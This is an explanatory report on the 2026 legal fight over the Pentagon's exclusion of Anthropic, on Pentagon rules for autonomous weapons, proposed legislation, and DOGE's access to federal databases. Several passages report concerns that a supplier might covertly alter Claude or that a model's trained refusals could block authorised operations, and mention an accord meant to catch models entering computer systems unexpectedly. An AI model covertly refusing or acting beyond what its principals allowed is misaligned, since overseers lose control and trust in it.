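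The government's best answer was that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without any penalty, and officials acted only after Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" clause. Officials also kept negotiating after the company went public, which they would have been unlikely to do if they had wanted to punish it for speaking. Lin thought that the private talks were going well while the government publicly punished Anthropic for its criticism, and that the Pentagon might quietly have signed a deal once it had made an example of the company. She also pointed out that the restrictions had been in force for two years, and that nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers.

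I would not put much weight on the timing in either direction.

In his statement of 26 February, Amodei both refused the clause and criticised the government's position, and the punishment came the next day. In a more telling court filing, the government's lawyers wrote that the Pentagon feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights. If so, signing the clause would not have removed the risk, and the refusal to sign cannot fully explain the designation.

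Courts give the government more freedom to react to speech when it is managing its own employees and contractors. Lin held that this looser standard did not apply, because a government-wide ban and an order to private companies go well beyond ending a contract. She added that Anthropic would have won even under that standard. At the July hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

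### Notice and a chance to respond

Anthropic also claimed that the government had denied it due process under the Fifth Amendment. A company can be entitled to a hearing when the government both disparages it and takes away a legal right, but disparagement alone is not enough. Lin found that the government had done both by in effect calling Anthropic an adversary and taking away its right to compete for federal work.

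She relied heavily on *Hesai*, a case the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. The Pentagon had put Hesai, which makes laser sensors, on a public list of Chinese military companies. The appeals court held that the Pentagon should first have notified Hesai, disclosed its unclassified evidence and let the company respond in writing, unless the Pentagon could show a particular need for urgency.

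The government argued that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration afterwards, or sue. Lin accepted that a later hearing is enough in a real emergency, such as when the government must freeze a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it. But the Pentagon decides when to install any new Claude model, so its fear about future models was no reason to hurry. Secrecy was no obstacle either, because the government filed its entire record on the public docket. An earlier exchange with Anthropic could also have corrected the memorandum's main error, the belief that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation.

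### The breach of Section 3252

Michael argued in his memorandum that Anthropic's restrictive terms gave the company an "operational veto" and therefore met the definition in Section 3252. Lin held that the definition covers covert acts and hacks, not a public position on contract terms.

The government asked the court to defer most to its predictions about supply-chain risk. Its lawyers told Lin in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon has difficulty evaluating them, Fortune (2026) reports. That difficulty is real, but it applies equally to the suppliers the Pentagon kept. Only the loss of trust was specific to Anthropic, and Lin found no basis for inferring from months of open argument that the company would resort to secret sabotage.

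She also found that officials had skipped required steps. Section 3252 requires a written finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and a notice to Congress that discusses the alternatives. Hegseth's finding repeated the statute's wording, and his six identical letters to congressional committees discussed no alternatives. Pentagon rules also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote it instead. He said that reorganisations in 2025 had moved the job to his office, but did not claim that anyone had amended the rule. The government called these errors harmless, but Lin disagreed. The choice of assessor seems especially important, because an intelligence official with no part in the talks would have been better placed to judge whether the supplier was dangerous or merely stubborn.

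Finally, she concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext. In a 17 March declaration, Michael said Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk in model updates.

### The claim Anthropic lost, and the remedy

Anthropic also argued that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin rejected this claim because the company had cited four procurement laws only in passing, and because a president who exceeds his powers under a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. She still blocked the order, because its purpose was retaliatory and Anthropic had not received due process. Her ruling leaves open whether a president could order all agencies to drop a supplier for a legitimate reason.

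Anthropic also brought a claim under a law that bars agencies from imposing sanctions without legal authority. It won this claim against the Pentagon and eight other agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department. It lost against five others, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, because the evidence did not show that those agencies had made a final decision.

The government wanted Lin to send the designation back for correction while leaving it in force, as the D.C. Circuit had done in *Hesai*. She refused because *Hesai* involved only procedural errors, whereas Hegseth had also misapplied the statute. She held that Anthropic was entitled to have the designation and the contractor ban set aside. She held that it was also entitled to a permanent injunction, because setting aside the Pentagon's actions would not stop other agencies from carrying out Trump's order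 again. She refused to delay the injunction for seven days. As in March, agencies could still end their contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

### The supporting briefs

Fifteen groups filed briefs for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit on 22 April, and one filed for the Pentagon the next day, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the docket. Anthropic's supporters included 149 former judges, former service secretaries, Catholic theologians, and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google. Civil liberties groups had backed Anthropic earlier. The ACLU and CDT asked the court to hear their arguments for temporary relief in the *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). In San Francisco, EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) brought together digital-rights campaigners, free-speech lawyers and the libertarian Cato Institute.

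Industry groups focused on the effects on other companies. Technology associations filed a brief in Washington (TechNet, *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner*, 2026), and government contractors' associations filed one in San Francisco. The contractors' groups told Lin that their members had lost contracts and did not know what to do about products that already contained work done with Claude. They feared that the government could treat any of them as it had treated Anthropic, without findings or a hearing. These groups have a commercial interest in limiting the Pentagon's powers, but Lin had separate evidence that contractors were reconsidering their use of Claude. In another brief, 38 people who work in AI argued that the measures would discourage debate among those who best understand how the technology could cause a catastrophe.

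Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, supported the Pentagon. After Lin's judgment, he agreed with her that invoking national security cannot end judicial review, but thought she had given too little weight to commanders' uncertainty about what a supplier will allow. Lin's ruling partly addresses this, since it leaves the Pentagon free to drop such a supplier. That option helps less when the model is already inside another contractor's product and the Pentagon needs to find and remove it quickly.

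### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

At the May hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On 25 September they upheld the exclusion in an opinion by Katsas. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion that Claude posed a national-security risk covered by the statute.

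The main dispute was over the phrase "otherwise manipulate". Anthropic argued that because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", it should have a similarly hostile meaning. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in this way. The majority noted that "manipulate" appears twice in the definition, once for what a person does to a product and once for the effect on how the product works, and that the word does not always imply bad intent. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* summarises the resulting rule as covering what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever the supplier's reasons.

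The majority then applied this rule to Claude's training. Because Anthropic acknowledges that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, Katsas considered manipulation a "certainty", not merely a risk, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". He also wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude to block work the Pentagon considered authorised, as quoted in myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report. The background included reports that Anthropic had questioned Claude's use in a sensitive overseas operation. Press reports that Anthropic put in the record identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January.

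Claude's trained refusals show that Anthropic can shape what a model will do. But the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance existed only in the contract, and Anthropic's lawyer had told Katsas in May that the company could not currently train the first ban into the model. The majority's argument therefore also assumes that Anthropic might find a way to do so later. A court that defers to the Pentagon's predictions can accept that assumption fairly easily, but Lin could not, because she wanted evidence that Anthropic would act covertly.

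Anthropic's procedural challenge also failed. Hegseth had relied on the urgency exception, and the majority found that he had broken no limit in the statute or the Constitution. The planned six-month phase-out can be consistent with an urgent risk, because removing software from working systems too quickly could endanger an operation. But that danger does not explain why the Pentagon could not ask for Anthropic's response before signing. The company did get a review afterwards. It received the Pentagon's decision on reconsideration by 4 June, and that month the court consolidated a second petition with the first. The court later denied both.

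On retaliation, the majority concluded that officials had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its advocacy, despite the language of Hegseth's post.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, appointed by President George H. W. Bush, dissented. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the Section 4713 definition. That was the majority's conclusion, so the summary probably omits a "not". Even if so, she did not necessarily agree with Lin's findings about motive, because a judge who decides that a statute does not apply need not decide the constitutional claims.

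### Whether both rulings can be right

The two rulings are compatible as readings of the statutes. Katsas wrote that the majority had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco result, because the statute there refers to an "adversary," which suggests hostility, while the one before his court refers to "any person," which does not. Congress may well have wanted a narrow power for one kind of threat and a broader one for another. The weakness in the majority's reading is its breadth. Every developer deliberately shapes how its software works, and if that alone is manipulation, the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" add little to the definition.

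The findings on retaliation are harder to reconcile, even though the two courts reviewed different measures. Officials could have excluded Claude from Pentagon systems for a practical reason and told contractors to boycott the company to punish it. But Lin also found retaliation in the Section 3252 designation, which Hegseth signed on the same day as the Section 4713 exclusion. Michael's memorandum supplied the justification for the designation and, according to Bot Mutiny, most of the stated reasons for the exclusion. If both findings are right, the same officials must have had different motives for two decisions made on the same day and based largely on the same document.

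The rulings on due process are easier to reconcile, because Section 4713 contains an urgency exception. But the government can comply with a statute and still violate the Constitution, and *Hesai* required a particular reason for acting without notice. The full D.C. Circuit could decide that the two cases conflict.

The difference would matter to other suppliers. Suppose a company sells the army a translation model that it has trained not to write threats against civilians, and a psychological-operations unit wants to send such messages, which it believes are lawful. The army can buy a different model under either ruling. Under Lin's reading of Section 3252, it cannot designate the company without some evidence of likely subversion. Under the majority's reading of Section 4713, the trained refusal already meets the definition, and the army could try to have the Pentagon bar its other contractors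 from using the model in defence work. The Pentagon would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure would work, but a deferential court would probably accept a reasonable explanation.

A supplier that restricts use only by contract has a somewhat better defence under Section 4713, because it has not changed the product. OpenAI says it keeps control of filters that can block requests, so the majority's definition arguably fits OpenAI at least as well as Anthropic. A supplier trying to avoid exclusion might therefore prefer contractual restrictions to technical safeguards, even though the safeguards do more to prevent misuse.

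### What the Pentagon did while the cases ran

The removal order of early March gave the Pentagon's components 180 days, until the start of September, to comply. It is unclear how much they had removed by then. The Clearinghouse says that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began taking Claude out of its systems. In San Francisco, however, the government argued that Anthropic did not need an injunction, partly because the company had not yet lost its federal contracts. Both accounts could be true if officials restored some agreements after the March injunction. The Pentagon also told Lin's court that it was auditing its Anthropic software for malicious or unintended intrusions, but did not claim to have found any.

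Meanwhile, other parts of the government became more open to working with Anthropic. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, which uses its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity, and on 17 April Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. Lin cited news reports from around that time that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos. Officials might reasonably use a model to find software flaws but not trust it in combat, where an unexpected refusal could get people killed. But the government gave Lin no evidence to explain why it would collaborate with a supplier it considered an intolerable risk.

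The September ruling allows the Pentagon to continue the removal and to bar contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. It does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and as of 18 November the government was opposing the request. The Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing that month. Full appeals courts rarely rehear cases. If the judges refuse, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

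The parties paused a Ninth Circuit appeal that concerned only the March injunction. Lin's final judgment made that appeal largely moot, so the government would need to appeal the final judgment to contest her findings.

### How the two courts met the six tests

| Test | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | The Section 3252 designation, the two posts and the agencies' responses | The Section 4713 exclusion |
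| Access to secret facts | The government filed its whole record publicly | The Pentagon's reasons came largely from the same unclassified memorandum |
| Power to bind | Blocked the measures and held them unlawful | Could have set the exclusion aside, but upheld it |
| Speed | Temporary order after 17 days, judgment in under six months | Refused a stay after 30 days, judgment in under seven months |
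| Standing | Anthropic had lost customers and the right to compete for federal work | Anthropic was the company that the Pentagon had excluded |
| Acceptance | The government complied with the injunction while appealing | Anthropic sought a rehearing |

Both courts did well on standing and speed, at least for a supplier. People who feared mass surveillance had no comparable case, and groups such as the ACLU could only file briefs. Six months was still long enough for the Pentagon to replace much of the Anthropic technology at issue, so a late victory in Washington might have restored the company's right to compete but not its place in military systems.

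Jurisdiction caused more trouble, because no court could review all of Hegseth's decisions together. Anthropic could prove retaliation in one court and still be excluded under a decision reviewed by the other. Secrecy mattered less than it might have, because the dispute depended on ordinary emails, public posts and a short memorandum. Neither court needed to inspect Claude. Lin relied on unrebutted sworn evidence about Anthropic's access, while the majority in Washington relied on the company's admission that it trains the model to refuse.

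The evidence on acceptance is mixed. The government obeyed Lin's injunction for five months and identified no harm from doing so. But its lawyers would not agree to a permanent bar on the contractor boycott, even after conceding that Hegseth had no authority to order it, and Hegseth had not withdrawn the order by the time of her judgment. Complying also changed relatively little for the Pentagon, because the Section 4713 exclusion remained in force throughout and let it keep Claude out of defence work.

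## Who settles disputes inside the Pentagon, and what Congress has decided

Anthropic wanted its contract to keep Claude out of lethal autonomous warfare. Without such a contract, Pentagon officials apply the department's own rules on which weapons may choose their targets. The main rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It replaced a 2012 version and binds the whole department, but the department's leaders can rewrite it without asking Congress.

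### One weapon's path through Directive 3000.09

Suppose the Army wants a drone that circles over an enemy coast, recognises mobile missile launchers and attacks them without an operator's approval. The drone would be an autonomous weapon under the directive, which defines one as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. If a soldier had to pick each launcher first, the drone would be semi-autonomous and could go through ordinary procurement without a senior review.

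Some autonomous weapons are exempt as well, mainly those that defend bases, ships or uncrewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they fire only at objects and an operator can stop them. So a warship's crew could let a model shoot down a swarm of drones without senior review of the system, although a lawyer might have thought that Anthropic's ban covered this use. The coastal drone is an offensive weapon, so it needs approval twice.

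| Stage | Who must approve | What they verify |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment", the drone will keep to its intended area and time, test plans exist, and lawyers have done a preliminary review |
| Before fielding | The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman | Realistic tests have assessed the drone's reliability, operators have training and a clear way to switch it off, and lawyers have finished their review |

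The approval covers only the version of the drone that the officials reviewed. If the Army later retrained it to hunt radar trucks inland, the new targets and surroundings would probably differ enough to require both reviews again.

The Army itself has to submit the drone for review. It can ask a working group of officials, lawyers and testers whether a review is necessary, but it doesn't have to. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving it unclear which person or agency decides whether a review is necessary. This is a weakness, since a service in a hurry has a reason to describe its weapon as semi-autonomous. The directive partly addresses this by requiring procurement rules to make the service document any exemption it claims.

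All three officials must approve at each stage, and the directive's flow chart ends with an instruction not to develop or field a weapon that lacks approval. One refusal should therefore stop the drone. But the directive has no procedure for resolving a disagreement among the officials, and it gives the Army no appeal. A deadlock would probably go to the deputy secretary, who outranks the under secretaries and can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not define what counts as urgent. Any of the reviewing officials may request a waiver, so if the policy chief blocked the drone, the research chief could ask the deputy secretary to bypass the review. A waiver would not remove the separate duties to test the weapon and check that it is lawful.

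It is hard to tell how often any of this happens. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or the deputy secretary had waived the review for any that did. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons.

The directive also leaves out much of what Anthropic and the Pentagon argued about. It does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed aircraft or AI systems that are not weapons. The military can use a model to rank buildings for attack without senior review, as long as a person selects the targets.

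President Trump ordered the Pentagon, in a memorandum of 5 June 2026, to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid AI deployment and to produce an updated directive within 90 days, Small Wars Journal (2026) reports. That deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. A 2023 law requires the department to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so some legislators should know about a change before the public does.

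### The January 2026 memorandum

Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of 9 January (Department of War, 2026) is best known for requiring the "all lawful uses" clause, but it also changed how the Pentagon settles internal disagreements about data, testing and security.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office can now direct any part of the department to release data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. If the office wants an agency's intercepted phone traffic for a targeting model, for example, and the agency refuses, the agency has seven days to justify its refusal to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He either resolves the dispute or passes it to the deputy secretary.

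This channel quickly resolves disputes that two agencies might otherwise drag out for months. But only the side withholding the data has to justify itself within a deadline, and it does so to an official who also receives monthly reports on how quickly AI projects are moving. The procedure has no step for a privacy officer or for anyone whose records are in the files.

Hegseth also told Michael to set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly. The board can waive any requirement not set by statute and can send other obstacles up for immediate resolution. The obstacles Hegseth lists include data-sharing rules, contracting, testing and certification, and authorisations to operate (the security approvals that software needs before it runs on a military network). An official announcement on Air University's website describes the board as a "barrier removal SWAT team" inside Michael's office.

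Because Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, a broad reading of the board's power could let it waive the senior review of the Army's drone. If the memorandum is read alongside the directive, only the deputy secretary can waive that review. The memorandum does not mention the directive, and Pentagon lawyers could defend either reading. The directive also requires a new review after a substantial change, which is in tension with Hegseth's instruction to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release.

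Hegseth gave no official a right to contest a waiver. *Governance as a “Blocker”* argues that the memorandum turns governance from a baseline into an exception that officials negotiate. That seems accurate for internal rules, but it overstates the change for testing or contracting rules that Congress has written into law. Commanders also have a financial reason not to object, because the department will review the funding of exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", so an objector would have to argue against the secretary's stated policy.

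### Routes outside the chain of command

A tester, lawyer or commander who objects has some routes that Hegseth's memorandum cannot remove because they are set by statute. These routes differ mainly in who hears the objection.

The Pentagon's director of operational testing can report to the secretary without clearing the message with the under secretaries, and sends an annual report to Congress. The director also approves the operational test plans for major programmes. The director is probably the best route for evidence that the coastal drone mistakes buses for missile launchers, but the testing office needs people to run the tests. The administration's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

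Military lawyers (judge advocates) have a different kind of protection, in that officials may not interfere with the independent legal advice they give to commanders and service leaders. A commander can still reject the advice, and the lawyer has no tribunal to appeal to. Similarly, a commander who doubts an autonomous weapon has good reason to refuse some orders, because the directive forbids using such a weapon outside its approved role, but nobody outside the chain of command has to rule on the refusal.

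The vice chairman, like any member of the Joint Chiefs, has the unusual option of making recommendations to Congress about the department after first informing the secretary. A vice chairman who had voted against the drone and then seen the deputy secretary waive the review could report this to the defence committees. This would take courage, because the president can remove the vice chairman.

Any service member may also take a complaint to an inspector general or a member of Congress, and the law forbids retaliation. Directive 3000.09 mentions the department's inspector general only as one of the organisations that must follow it, and gives the office no part in reviewing weapons. The inspector general can still use the office's general powers to investigate whether officials skipped a review, but can't stop the weapon or overturn a waiver. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector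 general and many other inspectors general in January 2025, which may make staff less confident that the office will protect them.

### What Congress has passed and proposed

Congress sets military policy mostly through the annual National Defense Authorization Act. The act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, made Hegseth responsible for a department-wide policy on AI security and for training staff to recognise vulnerabilities specific to AI, according to MeriTalk. These duties concern the security of AI systems and do not determine who may use them or for what.

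After the Anthropic dispute, legislators proposed much more for fiscal 2027. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would write the senior review into law. An autonomous weapon would need human supervision, a way to stop it, and a fail-safe that lets people take manual control. It would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would have to maintain a repository of failures and near misses. The draft would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

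Small Wars Journal describes an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, as blocking the removal of humans from the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. The committee's text, as Arms Control Association summarises it, is weaker. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. The Army could still field its coastal drone if the drone passed the review. The main change is that the review would become a statutory requirement, which would put it outside the Barrier Removal Board's authority.

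ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), an advocacy group's appeal to both armed services committees, argues for legislation because the Pentagon has never defined "human judgment" and can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote. The Senate draft fully addresses the second problem but only partly addresses the first, because its list of features specifies what engineers should build but not how long an operator should look at a target before firing.

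The House armed services committee instead wanted the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called that a "big change". The extended directive would cover the model that ranks buildings for attack, which the present one does not. But because the Pentagon would be rewriting its own directive, a later secretary might find it easier to undo the change. The House bill would also create a programme for reporting AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

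| Measure | Status by 4 December 2026 | What it would create |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 defence act | Law | Rules on AI security and training |
| House fiscal 2027 bill | Passed the House 219–206 on 22 July | Wider weapons rules and an incident-reporting programme |
| Senate fiscal 2027 draft | Passed committee 18–9 in June; a vote to begin floor debate failed on 14 July | Rules, an incident repository, and a statutory basis for the Pentagon's own review |
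| Kelly bill, S. 4682 | Introduced 4 June; the Senate draft includes large parts of it | Rules on human judgment in the use of force |
| Coons–Reed bill | Introduced 8 June; the main basis of the Senate draft | Rules on human control, testing and civil liberties |
| Gillibrand bill | Introduced 2 June; the Senate draft omits its ban | A rule against using AI to target nuclear weapons |
| Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act | Proposed in the House in July | Human oversight requirements added to the directive |
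| Whitesides amendment | On the House committee's list of amendments | Notice and a chance to respond, before the Pentagon itself |
| Liccardo amendment | Failed in committee | A rule against blacklisting suppliers |

None of these measures would create an independent body to hear disputes. The senior review comes closest, and it would gain the force of law but keep the same kind of members. An incident repository would give investigators records to consult but would not decide disputes.

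Domestic surveillance gets less detailed treatment than weapons. The Senate draft would ban the use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The Arms Control Association considers the draft's protections less specific than those in other Democratic senators' proposals. Capitol Releases reports that the bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, on which the draft relies, would require impact assessments for higher-risk AI to protect civil liberties. A statutory ban would apply whichever supplier the Pentagon used, but people who suspected that the military was profiling them would still have difficulty establishing standing to sue.

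Coons and Reed mentioned attempts to blacklist AI companies when they introduced their bill, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026), but its main duties concern how the military uses AI. Two House proposals addressed the other issue in Anthropic's case, the power to exclude a supplier. Representative Sam Liccardo wanted to amend the Defense Production Act so that agencies could not blacklist a company for refusing to supply high-risk technology. Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* quotes an objection that Congress had not yet worked out its approach to AI and should not force one into that amendment.

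Representative George Whitesides proposed a narrower change. According to the House Armed Services Committee's list of amendments, the Pentagon would have to notify domestic suppliers with a facility security clearance when it acts on a supply-chain risk that affects them, and let them respond. It would also have to report more to Congress. Anthropic had such a clearance, so it would have qualified. But the Pentagon itself would have read Anthropic's response, and the amendment as summarised would not change the phrase "otherwise manipulate", on which the D.C. Circuit relied.

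The individual weapons bills vary in strictness. The House's Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act has sponsors from both parties. One of them, Don Beyer, said in a press release that no machine should have the power to decide on its own to kill a human (Axios, *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, 2026). The bill's requirements would apply in addition to Directive 3000.09 or any replacement, so a weaker new directive would not weaken them (U.S. House of Representatives, *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act*, 2026). The Debrief reports that the proposed HALO Act would confine autonomous weapons to areas, sets of targets and periods fixed in advance. These limits resemble those the directive already imposes, but Congress would have to vote to relax them.

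The weapons and surveillance provisions depended on a defence bill that neither chamber had passed in final form by 4 December. The dispute over the bill was mostly about money and Iran. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) warned in November that the futures of both defence spending and the authorisation act were uncertain. By early December negotiators had agreed to attach restrictions on chip sales to China, and Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that the text could appear within days. Congress has passed the act every year for half a century, so the bill itself was likely to pass, but the agreement on chips does not show whether the weapons and surveillance provisions survived.

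Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and have promised to investigate AI companies, government technology and surveillance. A House select committee on AI, or a joint one with the Senate, could call Pentagon officials and suppliers before the same panel. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that some incoming committee leaders oppose a select committee because it would intrude on their own committees' jurisdictions. Such a committee could expose misuse but could not order the Pentagon to end it without new legislation or control over funding.

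### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House has created two arrangements of its own since the September ruling. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on how the companies supervise their models. Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed the same day, directs agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for "Artificial Intelligence" in many official documents, so the accord's name does not refer to a more advanced kind of system.

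The signatories met administration officials on 3 December and set deadlines. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. An independent committee of each company's board should meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. The controls are meant to catch models that enter computer systems in unexpected ways.

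An auditor might discover that a model behaves dangerously, which would help the Pentagon as a customer. But the auditor and the board committee examine the company's conduct, not the government's. The published commitments give suppliers no way to complain about a military use and officers no way to challenge a waiver. Anthropic took part in the December meeting while the Pentagon was still defending the company's exclusion in court.

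Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management; and Michael. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) says the group has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend the government's role. The group will also review how agencies learn of AI breaches and failures.

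The announcement gives the group no power to hear complaints or issue rulings. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) describes the group's work on incidents as improving the response under existing authorities. The group could still help informally if an agency disagreed with the Pentagon about sharing intelligence data, since Clayton and Michael are both members. A supplier in Anthropic's position could expect less help, because Michael had negotiated against Anthropic and written the case for designating it, and Kupor's agency had blocked access to Claude.

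### Executive control or outside review

The first argument for leaving these decisions inside the executive branch is speed. Michael said, "Speed defines victory in the AI era" (GovCIO Media & Research, *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*). Even Coons and Reed (2026), who support more oversight, accept in the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* that China and Russia are adopting military AI at an accelerating pace. An internal board can meet within days, see all the classified evidence, and change its rules when a new model behaves differently, while Congress may need a year to amend a definition.

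The accountability argument against a supplier's veto also applies to an outside panel, because voters could not remove its members if launchers sank an American ship after the panel had blocked the coastal drone. Internal review can also produce real disagreement, because the policy chief, the acquisition chief and the vice chairman have different jobs and some reason to distrust one another's optimism.

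That argument weakens when one office does several of the jobs. Michael's office helps approve autonomous weapons before development, reviews refusals to share data and houses the group that waives internal rules. This can go wrong even without improper motives, because an official whose job is to speed up deployment will tend to see a cautious tester as an obstacle.

Most of these decisions are made long before a battle, so outside review need not slow one down. Building the coastal drone would take months or years, which leaves time for a panel with security clearances to check the test results and the legal review. The panel could work in secret and report to the defence committees. Requiring outside approval for each shot, or for an urgent change to a weapon already under attack, would be far harder to justify. Records and a later inquiry suit those cases better, and the Senate draft's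 requirement to preserve target-selection data would help.

A statute alone would leave enforcement mostly to Congress. People harmed by an autonomous weapon will usually be foreigners abroad, and US courts rarely hear their claims about military operations. Suppliers can generally enforce only their own rights. Congressional committees would have to notice a breach and respond with hearings or funding decisions. They also have smaller tools, and Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that the Senate bill would restrict some officials' travel until they meet set objectives.

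## DOGE and the fight over access to US government databases

When staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) began asking civilian agencies for their databases in early 2025, the agencies had no equivalent of the Pentagon's seven-day procedure for data disputes.

President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order on 20 January 2025 to modernise government technology and "maximize efficiency and productivity". Despite its name, it was never a government department. The order renamed an existing technology office the US DOGE Service, added a temporary organisation that would expire on 4 July 2026, and led to DOGE teams inside the agencies. The billionaire Elon Musk led DOGE at first. According to CBS News' *Supreme Court takes up dispute over watchdog group's bid to access DOGE*, DOGE led the dismissals of federal workers and cancellations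 of contracts across the government.

### How access to records gives control over AI

An AI model has almost no information about an ordinary citizen until someone connects it to that citizen's file. The Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays retirement and disability benefits, holds files on nearly everyone in the United States. According to the appeals court's opinions in the main case over these records, *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (Heytens, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), the files include citizenship status, bank account numbers, tax information and medical history.

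If an official joined those files to immigration and voter records, a model could list every recent immigrant who receives benefits and lives in a closely contested district. The agency that holds the files can prevent this by refusing to share them, but refusing does little once a copy exists elsewhere.

The type of access also matters, because administrators can usually change a system and decide who else may use it, which gives them several of the five powers at once. MeriTalk's *Judge Rules OPM Violated Privacy Act by Giving DOGE Broad Access* reports that 20 people from DOGE gained access to at least 14 systems at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) in under seven weeks. Nearly all 20 had administrator permissions, and the career staff who ran the databases temporarily lost theirs.

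### The Social Security case reaches the Supreme Court

DOGE staff asked the Social Security Administration for records that identified individuals. Career officials resisted, and some resigned. Michelle King, who was running the agency, reportedly quit in February 2025 over the requests. Her replacement, Leland Dudek, granted the access, which ended the disagreement inside the agency.

The public employees' union AFSCME, the American Federation of Teachers and the Alliance for Retired Americans, which together represent seven million people, sued in federal court in Maryland on 21 February. They relied mainly on the Privacy Act of 1974, which generally lets an agency share a person's record among its own staff only if they need it for their duties. They also used the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful agency decisions. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's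 history of the case lists further claims under laws on tax records, information security and Social Security, and under the constitutional rules for appointing senior officials.

The government answered that the DOGE team needed the records to detect fraud and modernise the agency's systems. It also argued that nobody suffers a concrete injury when one group of government employees rather than another sees a file.

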